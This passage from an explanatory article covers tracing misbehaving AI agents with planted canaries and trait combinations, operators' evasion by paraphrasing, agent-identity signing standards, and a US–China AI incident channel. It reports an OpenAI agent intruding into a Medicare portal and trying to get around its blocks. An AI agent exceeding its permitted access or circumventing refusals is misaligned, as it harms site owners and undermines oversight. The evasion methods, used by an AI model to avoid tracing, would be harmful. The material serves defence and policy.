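1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body plants canaries where the agent will read them, and notes when it does. A canary could be an invented reference number in a reply to a scammer's agent.
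3. The body sends the canaries and a narrow time window to every participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that contain enough of the canaries.
5. The provider warns, slows or suspends the account, or gives the matches to the authorised body for investigation.

The search takes place inside the provider's own systems, so the authorised body does not see unrelated sessions. Agents do not have to register in advance or reveal their owners to every site they visit.

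A long, unusual piece of text that the agent has already read can also serve as a canary, so a victim could sometimes trace an intrusion afterwards. Hugging Face might have traced its intrusion to OpenAI sooner this way, if OpenAI had also searched the logs of its internal tests. Services Australia could not have used this method because it had not noticed the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

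In the tests, an exact search found every random code planted in conversations and on test websites, as long as the code reached the model. Some codes never reach the model because an agent's software may summarise a page first. When a language model summarised the page, the best-placed visible codes still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

A hostile operator can destroy such codes by paraphrasing everything the agent reads. Against these operators, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of traits, such as a caller's mood and topic or a page's layout and style. The authorised body secretly picks five traits from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions that show at least three or four of them.

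| What the agent reads | Traits needed | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after the operator rewrites known traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Websites it is attacking | 4 of 5 | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to innocent customers. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter test that required six of nine traits cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Repeating the looser test with newly drawn traits would leave about two false matches if the errors were independent. Chocron and colleagues want people to review the matches before anyone acts on them, which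 seems essential.

The real error rates could be quite different. The researchers generated the conversations with a language model and tested their attacking agent, which ran on a small model, against 15 purpose-built challenges. They measured false matches for that agent on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and attack sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

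Evading detection makes an agent less effective, because the traits are tied to information it needs. The agent solved 46% of the challenges on unmarked test websites and 39% when the researchers planted six traits on them. Rewriting the traits reduced this to 17%. An operator who knew all the traits could drop every suspicious conversation, but would also lose 84% of the ordinary ones. A scammer who can contact thousands more people almost for free might accept that loss.

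The method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, but it can trace one that uses a downloadable model hosted by a company. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest and keeps its logs. If a provider ignores the request or lies, the authorised body gets no match and cannot tell whether the agent was using another provider or none. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to a company whose agent somebody else has hijacked.

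### The state of the standards

None of this is a finished standard. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which its website labels a draft. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, the paper outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of his planned November talk on NIST's next steps.

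The signing proposal is further along. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted it. The version that Meunier and Major published on 1 September 2026 is a work in progress that expires in March 2027. *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog's guide to the protocol, gives 30 April 2026 as the group's target for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work appears to be late. The same guide says that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures.

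No one seems to have published what share of agents sign their requests, so a site cannot judge how suspicious an unsigned request is.

### Comparing agents with aircraft

| Aviation | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| IFF challenge and reply | The site refuses an unsigned request and asks for a signature; the agent signs |
| Flight plan | A published card with the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests |
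| Radio warning | An error message, such as one for too many requests |
| Order to land | A block, or a demand that the operator stop the agent |
| Air traffic control's phone number | A contact address for the agent's provider |

The card comes from another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). The June version takes its fields, including one for contact addresses, from an existing registry for login software. A site could compare an agent's behaviour with its card, much as a controller compares a radar track with a flight plan. But the agent's owner writes the card, so an attacker can falsely describe an agent as a price-comparison service.

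A signature is also weaker evidence than an encrypted IFF reply. A military decides which aircraft receive its keys, so a valid reply shows that the aircraft is probably friendly. Anyone can create a web key, so a valid signature mainly shows that a site is dealing with the same party as last time. This is useful if that party has behaved well for a year, but nearly useless on a first visit. An agent with a bad reputation can also start again under a new web address.

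Stopping an AI agent is harder than stopping an aircraft. A fighter pilot only has to make one airliner land, but an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent, and blocking one leaves the rest running. An intercepted airliner also has a pilot on board who can understand the order, while an agent's operator may be asleep. The agent itself may try to get around a refusal, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal's blocks.

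The site also can't rely on writing "stop" on the page. If agents obeyed such text, vandals could halt them, and developers already try to make agents ignore instructions planted by strangers. A stop order would be safer if the site signed it and sent it to the provider, which could check it and shut down every copy of the agent at once. The provider would need someone on duty to do this. Pilots and controllers share an emergency frequency, but OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

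Some companies use contracts to require AI agents to stop on request. *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now* (Tome, 2026) reports that since 4 March, Amazon has required agents used by its sellers and outside developers to identify themselves as automated and to stop access immediately when it asks. The rule gives Amazon a party to hold responsible, but it does not bind an intruder who never signed the contract.

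### Privacy, gatekeepers and agents without credentials

The more precisely a signature identifies an agent, the more it reveals about the customer. If a provider signs for all its customers with one key, a site learns only which provider sent the agent. But if the site blocks that key because of one bad agent, it also blocks the provider's other customers, such as a hospital. If each customer has a separate key, the site can block just one, but different sites can compare records and follow that customer across the web.

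Tracing raises a more serious privacy problem, because a government could plant a canary on a dissident website and ask providers whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties with a legitimate reason and keep records for audit. These safeguards work only if the authority that decides what is legitimate can be trusted.

Requiring credentials would also give power to whoever checks them. Amazon runs its own agents and, Tome notes, is suing competitors it accuses of covertly sending agents to its site. Such a company has a commercial reason to call a rival's agent a security risk, though it may sometimes be right. Cloudflare helped write the signing draft and checks signatures for other people's websites, so its default settings could matter more than the text of the standard.

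Tome thinks careful companies should consider admitting only agents that declare their identity and limits. That would keep out some attackers, but also harmless agents such as a student's home-made research agent. An unsigned request is stronger evidence of an attacker when more harmless agents sign their requests. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit a site, ten of them are attackers, and no attacker signs. If 30% of the harmless agents sign, only 1.4% of the unsigned agents are attackers. If 95% sign, about 17% are, although by then attackers would have good reason to sign too.

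Meunier and Major leave the treatment of unsigned requests to each site. A sensible policy would let unsigned agents read public pages at a limited rate and require credentials to place an order or open private records. An agent could then browse the wholesaler's gloves without identifying itself until it placed an order.

### The US–China incident channel

When an agent crosses a border, the contact point may have to be a government. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government used the term "AI incidents" in its version. The two countries set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

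At earlier talks between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. This time the United States left chip controls out of its proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

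The channel between the US and China is meant to keep an accident from becoming a crisis. The Straits Times reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Some Chinese experts share the concern, including one cited by the newsletter aisafetychina who warns that other countries could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

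Much less is known about how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would share. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but his remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* do not indicate whether the channel was operating.

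In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He says both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The reporting duty seems the most important, because Washington would have had nothing to share until OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion.

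The country receiving a message must also decide whether to believe it, because a state that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim that an agent had escaped from a test. Logs would make an honest explanation more credible. So would a canary match, in which the victim supplies the planted text and the provider finds it in a test session. But to supply that text, a defence ministry would have to tell a rival which of its systems the agent had entered. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.
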